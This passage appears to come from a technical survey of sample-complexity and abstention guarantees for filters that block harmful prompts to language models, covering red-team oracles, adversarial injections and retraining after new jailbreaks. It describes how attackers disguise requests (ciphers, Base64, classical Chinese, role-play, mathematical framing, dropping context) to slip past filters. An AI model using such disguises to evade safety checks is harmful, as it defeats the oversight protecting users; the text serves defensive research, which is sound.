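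The lower bound concerns learners that can use robust training only as a black box, and it holds for specially constructed classes. A team that knows more about its filters may need fewer runs, and for some classes it may be able to deploy a single filter instead of a vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri consider classes with a number s such that, for any collection of filters, a single member of H matches the majority vote wherever less than a fraction 1/s of the collection differs from it. For these classes, a proper learner succeeds with on the order of (s·d·log s + ln(1/δ))/ε prompts.

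### Whether prompts meet the premises

The theorems allow any U, but they assume the learner knows it. A guarantee for synonyms and translations does not cover a cipher that attackers invent next month. Rephrasings the team cannot list in advance need a different kind of guarantee.

The team must also be able to search U(x) without missing errors. Step 4 of the proof says that a filter that is wrong on a witness did not train on that prompt, because robust training would have found the error. If the search can miss errors, this step fails. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) acknowledges that practical attack methods do not always find an error that exists. Random sampling is a weak substitute. If one rephrasing in 1,000 gets a harmful request past the filter, 100 random rephrasings find an example only about 10% of the time. The test on 299 held-out prompts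 likewise certifies the robust error only if the team checks all of U(x) or has a search that never misses an error.

Every rephrasing must also have the same correct label as the original. Replacing "kill" with "end" in a question about a stalled computer process preserves the label, but a language model asked for a thousand paraphrases will sometimes change what the text requests. Suppose that 1% of rephrasings change the correct label, independently of each other. With 1,000 rephrasings per prompt, more than 99.99% of prompts then have at least one mislabelled rephrasing. Robust training would push the filter towards wrong decisions on those rephrasings, and a filter that judged every text correctly would have a measured robust error near 100%. A U with many rephrasings per prompt therefore needs far more accurate labels than an ordinary dataset.

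The realizable bounds also require some filter in H to be right on every rephrasing of every prompt. Dual-use requests can make this impossible. Consider a tenant who writes, "I'm locked out of my flat. How do I open the lock without a key?" and a burglar who writes, "My neighbour is away. How do I open her lock without a key?" If U allows a rephrasing to leave out the background, both prompts can be rephrased as "How do I open a lock without a key?" A filter that blocks this text makes a robust error on the tenant's prompt, and one that passes it makes a robust error on the burglar's. If 3% of traffic consists of prompts like the tenant's and 1% of prompts like the burglar's, every possible filter has a robust error of at least 1%.

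More labelled prompts cannot lower that minimum. Hanneke and Shaeiri's agnostic guarantee still applies, but it ensures only a robust error close to the best in the class. As in ordinary learning, the number of prompts needed grows almost like 1/ε if the best error is near zero, and otherwise like 1/ε².

A team can reduce the conflict by declaring different rephrasings for harmful and harmless prompts, since attackers rephrase until something works but the tenant usually asks once. U(x) can contain every allowed rephrasing if x is harmful and only x if x is harmless. The counting proof still works because it doesn't require the same rule for both labels. Blocking the bare question about the lock is then an error only when a harmless user sends exactly that question. If such users make up 2% of harmless traffic, the team must either accept a false-alarm rate of at least 2% or let through every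 burglar who drops the background.

Even when the correct decision is clear for every text, the filter may lack the computing power to make it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a filter with much less computing power than the model it guards cannot catch every harmful prompt, because an attacker can disguise a request so that the model can recover it but the filter cannot tell it apart from a harmless one.

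## Guarantees when the attacker's rephrasings are unknown

Suppose a filter scores prompts from 0 to 1, blocks those at or above a cutoff, and adjusts the cutoff after every mistake. An attacker sends a prompt that scores 0.5, and suppose the filter's decision is wrong whichever way it decides. If it passed the prompt, the correct cutoff is at most 0.5, and if it blocked the prompt, the correct cutoff is above 0.5. Either way, the correct cutoff could still be anywhere in that half of the range, and the attacker's next prompt scores in the middle of it. If this continues, the filter is wrong every time, even though some cutoff always agrees with all the labels so far.

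The attacker doesn't have to change any labels between rounds. Anyone who knows how a deterministic filter updates can work out its decisions in advance. For any number of rounds, there is one fixed cutoff that makes all those decisions wrong, and a guarantee that holds for every possible correct cutoff has to cover that one.

This class has a VC dimension of only 1. If scores are spread evenly and the filter always puts its cutoff midway between the highest score known to be harmless and the lowest known to be harmful, it makes about seven mistakes on average in the first million random prompts, compared with a million against the attacker.

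The number of mistakes can be limited if the score has finitely many levels. A score reported to three decimal places has 1,001 levels and therefore 1,002 distinguishable cutoffs. If the filter always gives the answer that most of the still-possible cutoffs would give, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most nine mistakes. In general, the limit is about log₂ of the number of levels.

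### The Littlestone dimension

The attacker's strategy is a tree with the first prompt at the root, and each possible correct label leads to a different next prompt. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) call this a mistake tree in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. A class of filters shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some filter in the class gives all the labels on that path. The Littlestone dimension of the class is the depth of the deepest complete tree it shatters.

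The Littlestone dimension is also the number of mistakes an attacker can force on the best deterministic online learner, which receives the correct label after each decision and can then update. For each prompt, this learner compares the filters that would remain if the prompt were harmful with those that would remain if it were harmless, and picks the label that leaves the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups cannot both keep the current dimension L, because their trees could then be joined under the new prompt into a tree of depth L + 1. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one.

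The Littlestone dimension is at least the VC dimension, because a shattered set gives a shattered tree in which every node at a given level uses the same prompt. By the halving argument used for the cutoffs, it is at most log₂|H|.

An attacker can force any number of mistakes when the filter is a linear classifier with real-valued weights. Setting all but one weight to zero turns the classifier into a cutoff on a single feature, and even these cutoffs have no mistake limit. With a margin of 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 adjustments whatever order the prompts arrive in, so an attacker can force at most 100 mistakes. This limit holds only if the attacker's prompts stay outside the margin, and an attacker who searches for the boundary will send prompts that fall inside the margin.

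Counting the bits in the stored weights gives another finite limit on mistakes. A probe on 4,096 activations with 16-bit weights belongs to a class of at most 2^65,552 filters, so no attacker can force more than 65,552 mistakes, which is less than 1% of traffic after 6.6 million prompts. The limit assumes that one of these probes correctly classifies every prompt the attacker sends, and that the team discovers every mistake. It also requires a learner that takes a majority vote over all the probes not yet ruled out, which no computer could do.

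### Learning from an attack oracle

The theorems for declared rephrasings assume that the learner knows the rephrasing map U. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* replaces this knowledge with a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a filter and a labelled prompt x, and the oracle either confirms that the filter classifies every text in U(x) correctly or returns one that the filter misclassifies.

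The paper's simplest method combines the oracle with an online learner. It submits each training prompt in turn to the oracle, along with the current filter. Whenever the oracle returns a text, the learner updates on it. Training stops after a full pass in which the oracle returns nothing.

The bound depends on the Littlestone dimension, L, because the oracle may act like the attacker with the midpoint strategy and always return the text that is hardest for the learner. The online learner still makes at most L mistakes, so at most L passes contain an update. With one final pass without updates, n prompts require at most n(L + 1) oracle calls.

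The method needs on the order of (L + ln(1/δ))/ε labelled prompts. At most L prompts cause updates, and deleting the others leaves the final filter unchanged, so the block argument for filters determined by a few prompts also applies to robust error. If some probe through the origin keeps a margin of 0.1 on every rephrasing, that argument again gives 28,325 labelled prompts for ε = 1% and δ = 5%, and the method needs at most 2.9 million oracle calls.

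The paper proves that a class is learnable with a perfect oracle, for every possible U, if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. The proof builds a different U from each of N cutoffs. The learner needs at least ½·log₂(N − 1) oracle calls to find out which U applies, even if it already knows the distribution of ordinary prompts. A probe with unrestricted real weights is therefore learnable when U is known but not when the learner has only the oracle.

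Some classes have a Littlestone dimension far above d, so the simple method needs many labelled prompts for them. A more elaborate method in the same paper needs a number of prompts that depends only on d and the dual VC dimension d*, but its limit on oracle calls, ignoring constants and logarithms, is L times 2 to the power d²d*². For linear classifiers d* = d, so with d = 4,097 that exponent is about 3 × 10^14. Montasser points out that the 2026 bagging theorem reduces the limit to L times a polynomial in d and d*. Bagging takes a vote over only a modest number of robust training runs, and the oracle can supply the errors for each run.

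### A red team as the oracle

A red team does part of the oracle's job when it looks for wordings that get a harmful request past the filter. But a red team that finds nothing may have missed a wording that works. The oracle can confirm that no such wording exists, and the training method uses that confirmation as its stopping condition.

The oracle also has to take harmless prompts and find innocent rewordings that the filter wrongly blocks, which red teams seldom do. The 2.9 million calls are about 15 times the number of attempts in the red-teaming of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and a single call may take many attempts.

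A weaker guarantee better fits how a real red team works. The team attacks the current filter with fresh prompts, the filter updates after each successful attack, and training stops once enough attacks in a row fail against one version. For a probe with a margin of 0.1, there are at most 101 versions. If the allowed 5% chance of a wrong conclusion (δ) is split equally among them, 758 failed attacks in a row are enough to show that the final version's error against this attacker is below 1%. The process takes at most 101 × 758 = 76,558 prompts.

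The guarantee covers only future attacks by the same attacker using the same methods. It does not extend to a stronger attacker, and red-teamers who learn from experience soon change how they attack. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* acknowledges this, but argues that its method is still useful because it can turn any new attack into a defence without analysing how the attack works.

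### Why abstention needs unlabelled prompts

Every guarantee so far requires some access to the attack during training, through a declared U, an oracle or a cooperative red team. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops this requirement and allows any test prompts, but it lets the filter abstain and see a batch of unlabelled test prompts before deciding when to do so.

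A filter that cannot abstain has no useful guarantee against unknown rephrasings. For example, if all the training prompts are in English and the attackers write in Finnish, the labels may give no information about the new prompts, leaving the filter to guess.

The filter also needs unlabelled prompts to decide where to abstain. Suppose it blocks an interval of scores, and all 1,000 labelled prompts are harmless. Any harmful interval must then lie in a gap between two neighbouring labelled scores, but it could be in any of these gaps. A filter that abstained in every gap would abstain on almost all new prompts.

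If the filter receives 10,000 unlabelled test prompts together, it can abstain on those in gaps that hold more than 100 and pass the rest. The harmful interval fits inside one gap, so the filter misses at most 100 harmful prompts, or 1% of the batch. Ordinary traffic puts about ten prompts in a typical gap and rarely more than 100 in any, so the filter rarely abstains on ordinary users. An attacker who finds one mistake and repeats it thousands of times crowds a gap, which the filter can detect only from the batch because each prompt looks normal by itself.

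### The Rejectron algorithm

Rejectron, an algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues, extends this idea to any class of finite VC dimension. It takes n labelled training prompts, n unlabelled test prompts and a tolerance ε.

1. Train a filter h that makes no errors on the training prompts.
2. Search H for a filter c that agrees with h on every training prompt and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test prompts as possible.
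3. If c and h disagree on at most a share ε of the test prompts, stop.
4. Otherwise, abstain from now on wherever c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

The search in step 2 is ordinary training on an artificial dataset. The dataset contains n + 1 copies of each training prompt, labelled as h labels them, and one copy of each remaining test prompt with the opposite label. Because of the copies, a classifier that disagrees with h on even one training prompt makes more errors there than it could avoid on all the test prompts. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test prompts, so at ε = 1% there are at most 100 rounds.

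The algorithm cannot stop while h misclassifies more than a share ε of the remaining test prompts. The correct filter belongs to H and agrees with h on the training prompts, so the search would find either it or a filter that disagrees with h even more.

Rejectron rarely abstains on ordinary traffic because it never abstains on a training prompt. Up to 1/ε filters determine where it abstains, so its abstention rule comes from a class of VC dimension roughly d/ε. A rule from such a class that abstains on none of the n training prompts will abstain on a share of ordinary traffic of order d/(εn), ignoring logarithmic factors. Setting this share equal to ε gives a rate of order √(d/n) for both errors and abstentions.

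For the probe with d = 4,097 and ε = 1%, d/ε² is about 41 million prompts. The theorem's constants and logarithm raise this to 2.65 billion labelled prompts, plus as many unlabelled ones, compared with 11.4 million under the ordinary growth-function bound. With the larger samples, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence even if the attacker knows h and all the training data before writing the test prompts.

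Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound of order √(d/n). A blocklist of 4,097 exact texts, which has the same VC dimension as the probe, shows why. Suppose there are 409,700 unusual texts, of which 4,097 are harmful, and together they make up 1% of ordinary traffic. A sample of 41 million prompts misses about 37% of them. Attackers then send all 409,700 equally often. If the filter abstains on the texts it has never seen, it abstains on 0.37% of ordinary traffic. If it lets them through, it misses harmful texts that make up 0.37% of the attackers' traffic. More unlabelled prompts don't help, because the difficulty remains even if the learner knows both distributions exactly.

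Label errors do more damage here than in ordinary learning. If the best filter in the class has an error rate of η on both old and new prompts, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of √η. If η is 1%, the combined rate could be around 10%.

### What abstention costs a live service

Rejectron limits how often the filter abstains on prompts from the training distribution. It cannot guarantee a fixed limit for the attackers' prompts, because abstaining on all of them may be the only safe choice. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the abstention rate on new traffic is at most the rate on old traffic plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is 0% if the distributions are identical and 100% if they have no prompts in common, in which case the limit rules nothing out.

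If a service receives a million prompts a day and sends 1% of them to a slower check, that check handles 10,000 prompts a day. If attackers add 200,000 unfamiliar prompts, it may have to handle 210,000. Attackers could do this deliberately to raise the bill if the check is a larger model, or to create a backlog that delays everyone if it is a team of people. Harmless new users have the same effect when their prompts are unfamiliar. A service that opens in Brazil with no Portuguese in its training data might send every Brazilian user's prompts to the slower check.

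Timing is another problem. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running an offensive-image detector once a day and taking down images afterwards. A language model's answer is harder to withdraw once the user has read it. The service could apply an abstention rule computed from yesterday's prompts, but the guarantee would then hold only if today's prompts came from the same distribution as yesterday's, and attackers can change their prompts overnight.

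Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a price on abstention instead. A mistake costs 1 and an abstention costs a smaller amount α. Their algorithm chooses where to abstain so as to minimise the worst total cost that any filter consistent with the training labels could imply. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost per test prompt is at most

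α × (share of test prompts that attackers altered) + (2d·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n

The second term falls like d/n instead of √(d/n). For the probe, it reaches 1% at 20.7 million labelled prompts. If a slower check counts as a twentieth of a mistake and attackers alter 20% of the prompts, the first term adds another 1%.

This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which concerns a different guarantee. In the blocklist example, attackers alter nearly the whole batch, so the first term already allows for abstaining on all of it. The formula gives no separate protection to ordinary users who send the same unusual texts. For a service that has the capacity to run its slower check, total cost is probably the more sensible target, and it needs less than a hundredth of the labels.

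### Attacks mixed into a stream of ordinary prompts

Goel and colleagues removed the need for a batch. Prompts arrive one at a time, T in total. Each is either a clean prompt, drawn at random from a fixed distribution, or one injected by the attacker. The attacker may inject any number of prompts, and the filter isn't told which ones they are. The filter blocks, passes or abstains on each prompt, then learns the correct label. Mistakes count against it on all prompts, but abstentions count only on clean ones.

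If the learner knows the clean distribution, the total of mistakes and clean abstentions can be very small. Goel and colleagues proved a limit of order d²·log T, and *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reduced it to d·log T. For the probe, the reduced limit is about 295,000 mistakes in a billion prompts, with at most two clean abstentions on average.

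Their method tracks uncertainty with a sum over k from 0 to d. Each term is T^k times the probability that the remaining filters can shatter k random clean prompts. When a prompt arrives, the learner calculates what the sum would become under each label. If both values exceed three quarters of the current sum, it abstains. Otherwise it chooses the label with the larger value, so a mistake cuts the sum by at least a quarter. The sum starts no higher than (1 + T)^d and never falls below 1, which limits the number of mistakes.

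With a cutoff filter and T = 1 million, an attacker who always splits the uncertain range into two parts with equal shares of clean traffic causes 20 mistakes. After that, the filter abstains whenever the attacker tries to split the range again. This affects almost no ordinary users, because the range now contains less than a millionth of clean traffic.

This method requires knowing the distribution of ordinary prompts, including exact shattering probabilities, and few services know it that precisely. Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that without this knowledge, the total must be of order √T even when d = 1.

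For a million prompts, the construction has about 1,000 blocks of 1,000 prompts. Each block draws its prompts from about 1,000 new texts, exactly one of which is harmful. One block, chosen at random, is clean, and the attacker injects all the others, but the filter can't tell them apart. Passing a new text is a mistake about one time in 1,000. Abstaining also counts as an error about one time in 1,000, when the block is the clean one. Neither choice is better, and the filter makes several hundred errors over a million prompts. A filter given the clean distribution would recognise the clean block and abstain on all the others.

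Edelman and Goel also proved an upper bound of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, for linear classifiers on two features. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first bound for every class of finite VC dimension. It limits total failures to order d²·T^(3/4) if the attacker fixes the injections in advance. For the probe, d² is 16.8 million, so the bound exceeds the number of prompts, and guarantees nothing, until T passes d^8, or about 10^29.

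Blanchard and colleagues closed this gap in November 2026 with a limit of order √(dT) and proved it the best possible up to a constant. Ignoring constants, the failure rate is then √(d/T), so reaching 1% takes about d/ε² = 41 million prompts, the same as for Rejectron. A simpler version of their algorithm has explicit constants. With these included, it takes about 2.2 billion prompts to bring both mistakes and clean abstentions below 1% of traffic.

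Blanchard and colleagues count sets of past prompts whose labels would be undetermined if the learner forgot them. They do not estimate the shattering probabilities from past traffic, because an attacker could distort the estimate by injecting thousands of copies of one text. At any moment, the learner would abstain on only a limited number of the clean prompts seen so far if each had arrived last. Clean prompts come in random order, so the newest is no more likely than the others to be one of these.

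The basic model assumes that the learner sees the correct label of every prompt, so T is also the labelling budget. This assumption fits prompt filtering poorly. Blanchard and colleagues prove nearly the same limits when labels stay hidden after an abstention. A filter usually does get a label when it abstains, because the slower check supplies one, but when the filter wrongly passes a harmful prompt, the team may never find out.

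### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker chooses each injection after seeing the earlier clean prompts and the filter's decisions. The argument about random order fails against such an attacker, because a different order of clean prompts would have led to different injections.

The known limits for this case cover only classes with a finite "reduction dimension", which means that fixing the labels of a few prompts cannot produce too many different subclasses. Linear classifiers qualify. The table compares the limits for the probe when the clean distribution is unknown, ignoring constants and logarithms.

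| Attacker | Published | Limit on total failures | Prompts until the limit is below 100% | Prompts until it is below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes injections in advance | February 2026 | d²·T^(3/4) | 10^29 | 10^37 |
| Fixes injections in advance | November 2026 | √(dT) | 4,097 | 41 million |
| Adapts | February 2026 | d^4.67·T^(3/4) | 10^67 | 10^75 |
| Adapts | November 2026 | √(d^5·T) | 10^18 | 10^22 |

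The logarithms matter in the last row, where the limit on mistakes contains a factor of (log T)^5. The only lower bound for adaptive attackers is √(dT), which was already proved for attackers who plan ahead. Nobody knows whether adapting makes the problem that much harder for linear classifiers or whether the proofs give a higher limit than necessary.

Yu and Blanchard asked whether any algorithm for general classes can keep failures to a vanishing share of traffic against adaptive attackers, with only polynomial dependence on d. Blanchard and colleagues list this question as still open. They also leave open whether any of these methods can run efficiently, since calculating the methods' measure of uncertainty typically takes time exponential in d.

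For a probe with 16-bit weights, the limit of 65,552 mistakes holds even against adaptive attackers and without any abstentions. After only 6.6 million prompts, this is an error rate of at most about 1%. Collecting enough labels is therefore less of an obstacle for such a probe than three other requirements: a feasible algorithm, a probe in the class that correctly classifies everything attackers will send, and a way to find the harmful prompts that got through.

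## Retraining the filter after new attacks

When an attack gets through, the team usually changes the filter. Even a sensible change can invalidate the original guarantee, because bounds on training error depend on the set of filters the team was considering before it saw the data.

Suppose five harmful prompts get past a keyword filter. The team notices that all five contain "for my screenplay" and adds a rule that blocks the phrase. The new filter is certain to catch those five prompts, whatever its true error, because the team wrote the rule to match them. The finite-class bound relies on a filter with true error of at least ε catching all five with probability at most (1 − ε)^5, but here the probability is 1.

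### Which changes stay inside the class

| Change after an attack | Effect |
|---|---|
| Retraining the same probe or moving its threshold | Stays inside the class |
| Adding a word from the declared candidate list | Stays inside the class |
| Rewording a policy within the declared length, with the same frozen model | Stays inside the class |
| Reading another layer of the model | Stays inside only if the team declared that layer |
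| Adding a new feature or a hand-written rule | Enlarges the class |
| Switching to a new base model | Enlarges the class |
| Deciding that another kind of content is harmful | Changes the correct labels |

Even inside the class, prompts that an earlier filter missed are a biased sample.

The last row differs from the others because the correct labels change. Suppose a service decides to block gambling tips, which make up 2% of the prompts it had labelled harmless. A filter that follows the new rule perfectly now disagrees with 2% of those labels, so the team has to relabel those prompts. This is easy to overlook when the filter is a written policy, because any new text of up to 500 tokens belongs to the declared class, even though the edit may change which decisions are correct.

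### Planning the changes in advance

A team that can foresee how its filter will grow can declare a sequence of classes H₁, H₂ and so on before seeing the data. It gives each class a weight w_k, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allows class k a failure probability of δ·w_k. UBC's *Structural Risk Minimization*, lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, proves by a union bound that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every filter in every class H_k satisfies

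true error ≤ training error + ε_k(n, δ·w_k)

Here ε_k(n, δ) is the gap that uniform convergence guarantees for class k alone. In the realizable setting, a finite class needs

n ≥ (ln|H_k| + ln(1/w_k) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

This is the prior-weighted bound applied to whole classes instead of single filters. A typical weight for class k is 6/(π²k²), which gives the tenth class about 0.6% of δ. At ε = 1%, that class needs 510 more prompts than if it were the only one the team had declared. Structural risk minimisation trains the best filter in each class and keeps the one with the lowest bound. As UBC explains, the search can stop once no later class could give a lower bound.

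If the team has no reason to favour any of N classes, it can merge them into one. On any n prompts, the merged class produces at most as many labelings as the N classes produce in total, so the logarithm of its growth function exceeds that of the largest class by at most ln N. A team that can choose any of 50 frozen models for its probe needs 391 extra prompts under the finite-class bound and about 1,130 under the growth-function bound.

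The bound can cover even hand-written rules if the team declares the language it will write them in. There are 96^50 patterns of 50 characters from a set of 96. Allowing the team to add any one of them would have covered the screenplay rule, and requires about 22,800 more prompts at ε = 1%.

Neither method covers a class that the team invents after seeing the data. If the team switches to a model released after the attack, and nobody had listed that model or anything that would include it, the formula has no valid N. Only new prompts can then provide a guarantee.

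### A fresh test set for each round

The zero-failure rule doesn't depend on how the team built the filter, so the team can certify each new version on harmful prompts that it collects after freezing that version. For all the certificates to hold together with probability 1 − δ, the rounds have to share δ. Giving round t a share of δ/(t(t+1)) works for any number of rounds, because 1/(t(t+1)) equals 1/t − 1/(t+1) and these differences add up to at most 1. Round t then needs

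n ≥ ln(t(t+1)/δ) / ln(1/(1−ε))

For a 1% miss rate and δ = 5%, the filter must catch all of 368 harmful prompts in the first round and all of 766 in the tenth. Ten rounds take 6,230 prompts in total. A team that retrains weekly would need 1,087 in the last round of the year, so the number needed per round grows slowly.

The team may examine the prompts that the filter missed and train on the old test prompts, as long as it never uses them to certify a later version. If the tenth version misses a test prompt, it fails certification, and the repaired version counts as the eleventh round.

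The tenth certificate covers the distribution from which the tenth set of prompts was drawn. If those prompts came from live traffic while version nine was running, they reflect how attackers phrase requests to get past version nine. If a language model wrote them as variations on a known attack, the certificate covers that model's variations. Either way, the certificate does not cover what attackers will send once version ten is live.

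### Why frozen features don't count

A linear probe on 4,096 activations has a VC dimension of 4,097, even if the underlying model has 8 billion weights. Lecture notes from the University of Michigan prove a more general result. If filters block a prompt when a weighted sum of m fixed functions of the prompt is at least zero, and only the weights vary between filters, then the set of these filters has a VC dimension of at most m. For the probe, the functions are the 4,096 activations and a constant. The proof only requires the sum to be linear in the adjustable weights, so it doesn't matter how the model computes the functions.

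The functions must not depend on the labels. If the base model's developer trained on the team's labelled prompts, the model may have memorised them, and one of its activations could indicate which ones were labelled harmful. A probe that used only that activation would make no training errors but might be useless on new prompts. Young's results on public and newly written prompts raised the same suspicion about guard models.

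Training the base model together with the probe also violates the premise, because the class of possible filters then includes every setting of the base model's trainable weights. Even a small adapter raises the number of labelled prompts required from millions to billions.

Freezing the features doesn't necessarily make a retrained filter less accurate. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning a whole 3-billion-weight Llama model with training only a classification head on a frozen copy, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated February to December 2023. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

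| Training | Whole model | Head on frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| Weekly, with correct labels | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Weekly, with the filter's own labels | 99.8% | 95.6% |

With correct labels, the frozen model did as well as the fully trained one. When the filter labelled its own training data, the head got worse, probably because it made more errors to begin with and then trained on them.

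### AdaptiveGuard

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small filter, built from the 137-million-weight language model GPT-2, that updates itself when it receives unusual prompts. The filter measures how far a prompt's internal representation lies from those of the training prompts. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it treats the prompt as a new kind of attack and trains a low-rank adapter on it.

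The researchers disguised 1,050 harmful prompts using ten attack methods, and the detector flagged 992 of them. For each method, they used about 50 of the flagged prompts for updates and held out 50 for testing. Detection reached its best level after a median of two updates, each on one prompt, though the hardest method needed 38. The F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%. Fine-tuning every weight caught as many attacks but lowered the F1 score to 80%.

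When one filter was trained on all ten attacks in turn, it caught every test prompt. But Yang and colleagues tested each attack only right after the update for it, so the result doesn't show whether the final filter still catches the first attack. They also didn't test whether training on one attack helps the filter catch another it hasn't been trained on.

The test is also easier than real use because it leaves out the 58 attacks that the detector failed to flag, and because all the disguised prompts were harmful. A filter that learned to block anything in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, would get a perfect score on that attack but would also block every encoded file that a programmer pastes in. Catching 50 out of 50 prompts also certifies only that the miss rate is at most 5.8%.

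### A production filter that retrains on its failures

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update a filter with 1.7 billion weights. Each round of updates begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm a new threat and supply a description with at least 30 examples. The system then does the following:

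1. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new disguise, they work out its rewriting rules and apply them to plain prompts with known labels. For a new kind of harm, they imitate the examples and write harmless prompts on the same topic.
2. The system checks the labels and runs the current filter eight times on each example. It keeps every example that the filter gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some easy ones. This leaves 50% to 70% of the batch.
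3. It trains a new filter from the original base model on the examples kept from all rounds so far.
4. It deploys the new filter if the F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Otherwise it trains further or generates new data.

A round of retraining takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did the work by hand. The system handled 14 of 15 threats in two months. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages.

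The table follows six of these threats, in the order in which the filter trained on them.

| Threat | F1 originally | F1 just before its round | F1 just after | F1 after all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
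| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical disguise | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The filter improved greatly on each threat after training on it, and lost very little of its earlier performance. Scores on six general safety benchmarks never ended more than 0.3 points below where they began. But training on one threat helped only slightly with the next. Five rounds of training on other threats raised the score on mathematical disguises by only 11 points, and training on those disguises then added another 28.

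Training on one attack helped more against other attacks that used the same technique. Ming and colleagues also tested the filter on published attacks that used the same three disguises but were not in its training data. The round on classical Chinese raised the score on one such attack from 74.8 to 94.0, and the round on mathematical disguises raised the score on another from 77.3 to 92.4.

The gains may be somewhat exaggerated, because the test sets consist largely of prompts that a deployed filter had misclassified. The test sets are also small for certifying miss rates. Just after that round, the filter missed 4 of 357 harmful gambling prompts, which is enough to certify a miss rate of at most about 2.5%. The set on dangerous safety advice has only 128 harmful prompts, so even a perfect result would certify only a miss rate of at most 2.3%.

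Every version of the filter belongs to the same hypothesis class, because each is a setting of the same 1.7 billion weights. That class is far too large for a growth-function bound to be useful. The bound also assumes that training prompts are drawn at random from traffic, but language models wrote the new ones. Three of the six retraining rounds also added kinds of harm the filter had not been trained on, so some of the roughly 200,000 older training examples may now have the wrong label.

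Ming and colleagues gave AdaptiveGuard the same six threats. Its detector never responded to the false claims about territory or the dangerous safety advice, because their form didn't look unusual, so the filter didn't update. It scored 18.8 and 70.1 on them, respectively. Sangfor's staff can start a retraining round for such content, but only after they learn that it is getting through.

### Updating with very few labels

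In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a guard model on one example of each of six attack strategies and 1,000 generated variants per strategy. This cut the success rate of the same attacks by a factor of more than 240, but cut that of modified versions by a factor of only about 15. Text-matching rules written by a language model did well on the original attacks but much worse on the modified ones.

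*GuardrailAgent* (2026) adds missed attacks to a store of examples that the filter consults. In its feedback mode, average detection reached 80% after 90 attack prompts, well short of what certification at 1% would require.

Piet and colleagues used no human labels after the first month. Each week, they had their filter label the new prompts, then retrained it on those labels. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for a filter trained only on the first month. Retraining with correct labels instead of the filter's own did no better.

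Retraining a self-labelling filter works only if attacks change slowly, as they did in these data. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 templates, each combined with many different harmful requests. On two kinds of automated attack absent from the data, the filter caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that led to harmful answers. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers neither know about the filter nor try to get past it.

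### When the filter changes the prompts

Strategic classification allows people to change their prompts in response to the filter. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) studies a model in which each person starts with a prompt that they can change into at most k others. They see the filter first, and if it blocks their original prompt, they switch to a version that passes, if there is one. Switching does not change the label.

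For harmful prompts, this is the same as robust error, since the filter fails if any version gets through. For harmless prompts, the filter makes an error only if it blocks every version, because an innocent user who is blocked can also rephrase.

Cohen and colleagues prove that a filter needs on the order of d·log(k)/ε labelled prompts, up to further logarithmic factors, and that the dependence on k is unavoidable in general. Without a limit on k, some very simple classes cannot be learned. The result can be better for linear classifiers. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) extends Cullina and colleagues' result on attackers who move an activation vector by a limited distance, and shows that strategic behaviour never raises the VC dimension.

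The model's assumption that attackers always find a version that works is a safe one for a guarantee, but its other requirements are harder to meet. The team has to know which changes are possible and see prompts as they were before anyone disguised them. Cohen and colleagues point out that a learner can collect such prompts by temporarily accepting or rejecting everything, because nobody then gains by changing their prompt. For a harmful-content filter, that means either switching off the protection or closing the service.

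Performative prediction is more general. It describes traffic as a distribution D(θ) that depends on the weights θ of the deployed filter, without specifying why. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, ask whether repeated retraining settles on a stable filter, one that is already the best choice for the traffic it produces. Their condition is

s < γ/β

The sensitivity s is the most the distribution can move per unit change in the weights. β is an upper bound on how fast the slope of the training loss changes as the weights or the data change, and γ is a lower bound on the loss's upward curvature in the weights. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable filter by at most sβ/γ. If that factor is one half, seven retrainings remove more than 99% of the distance.

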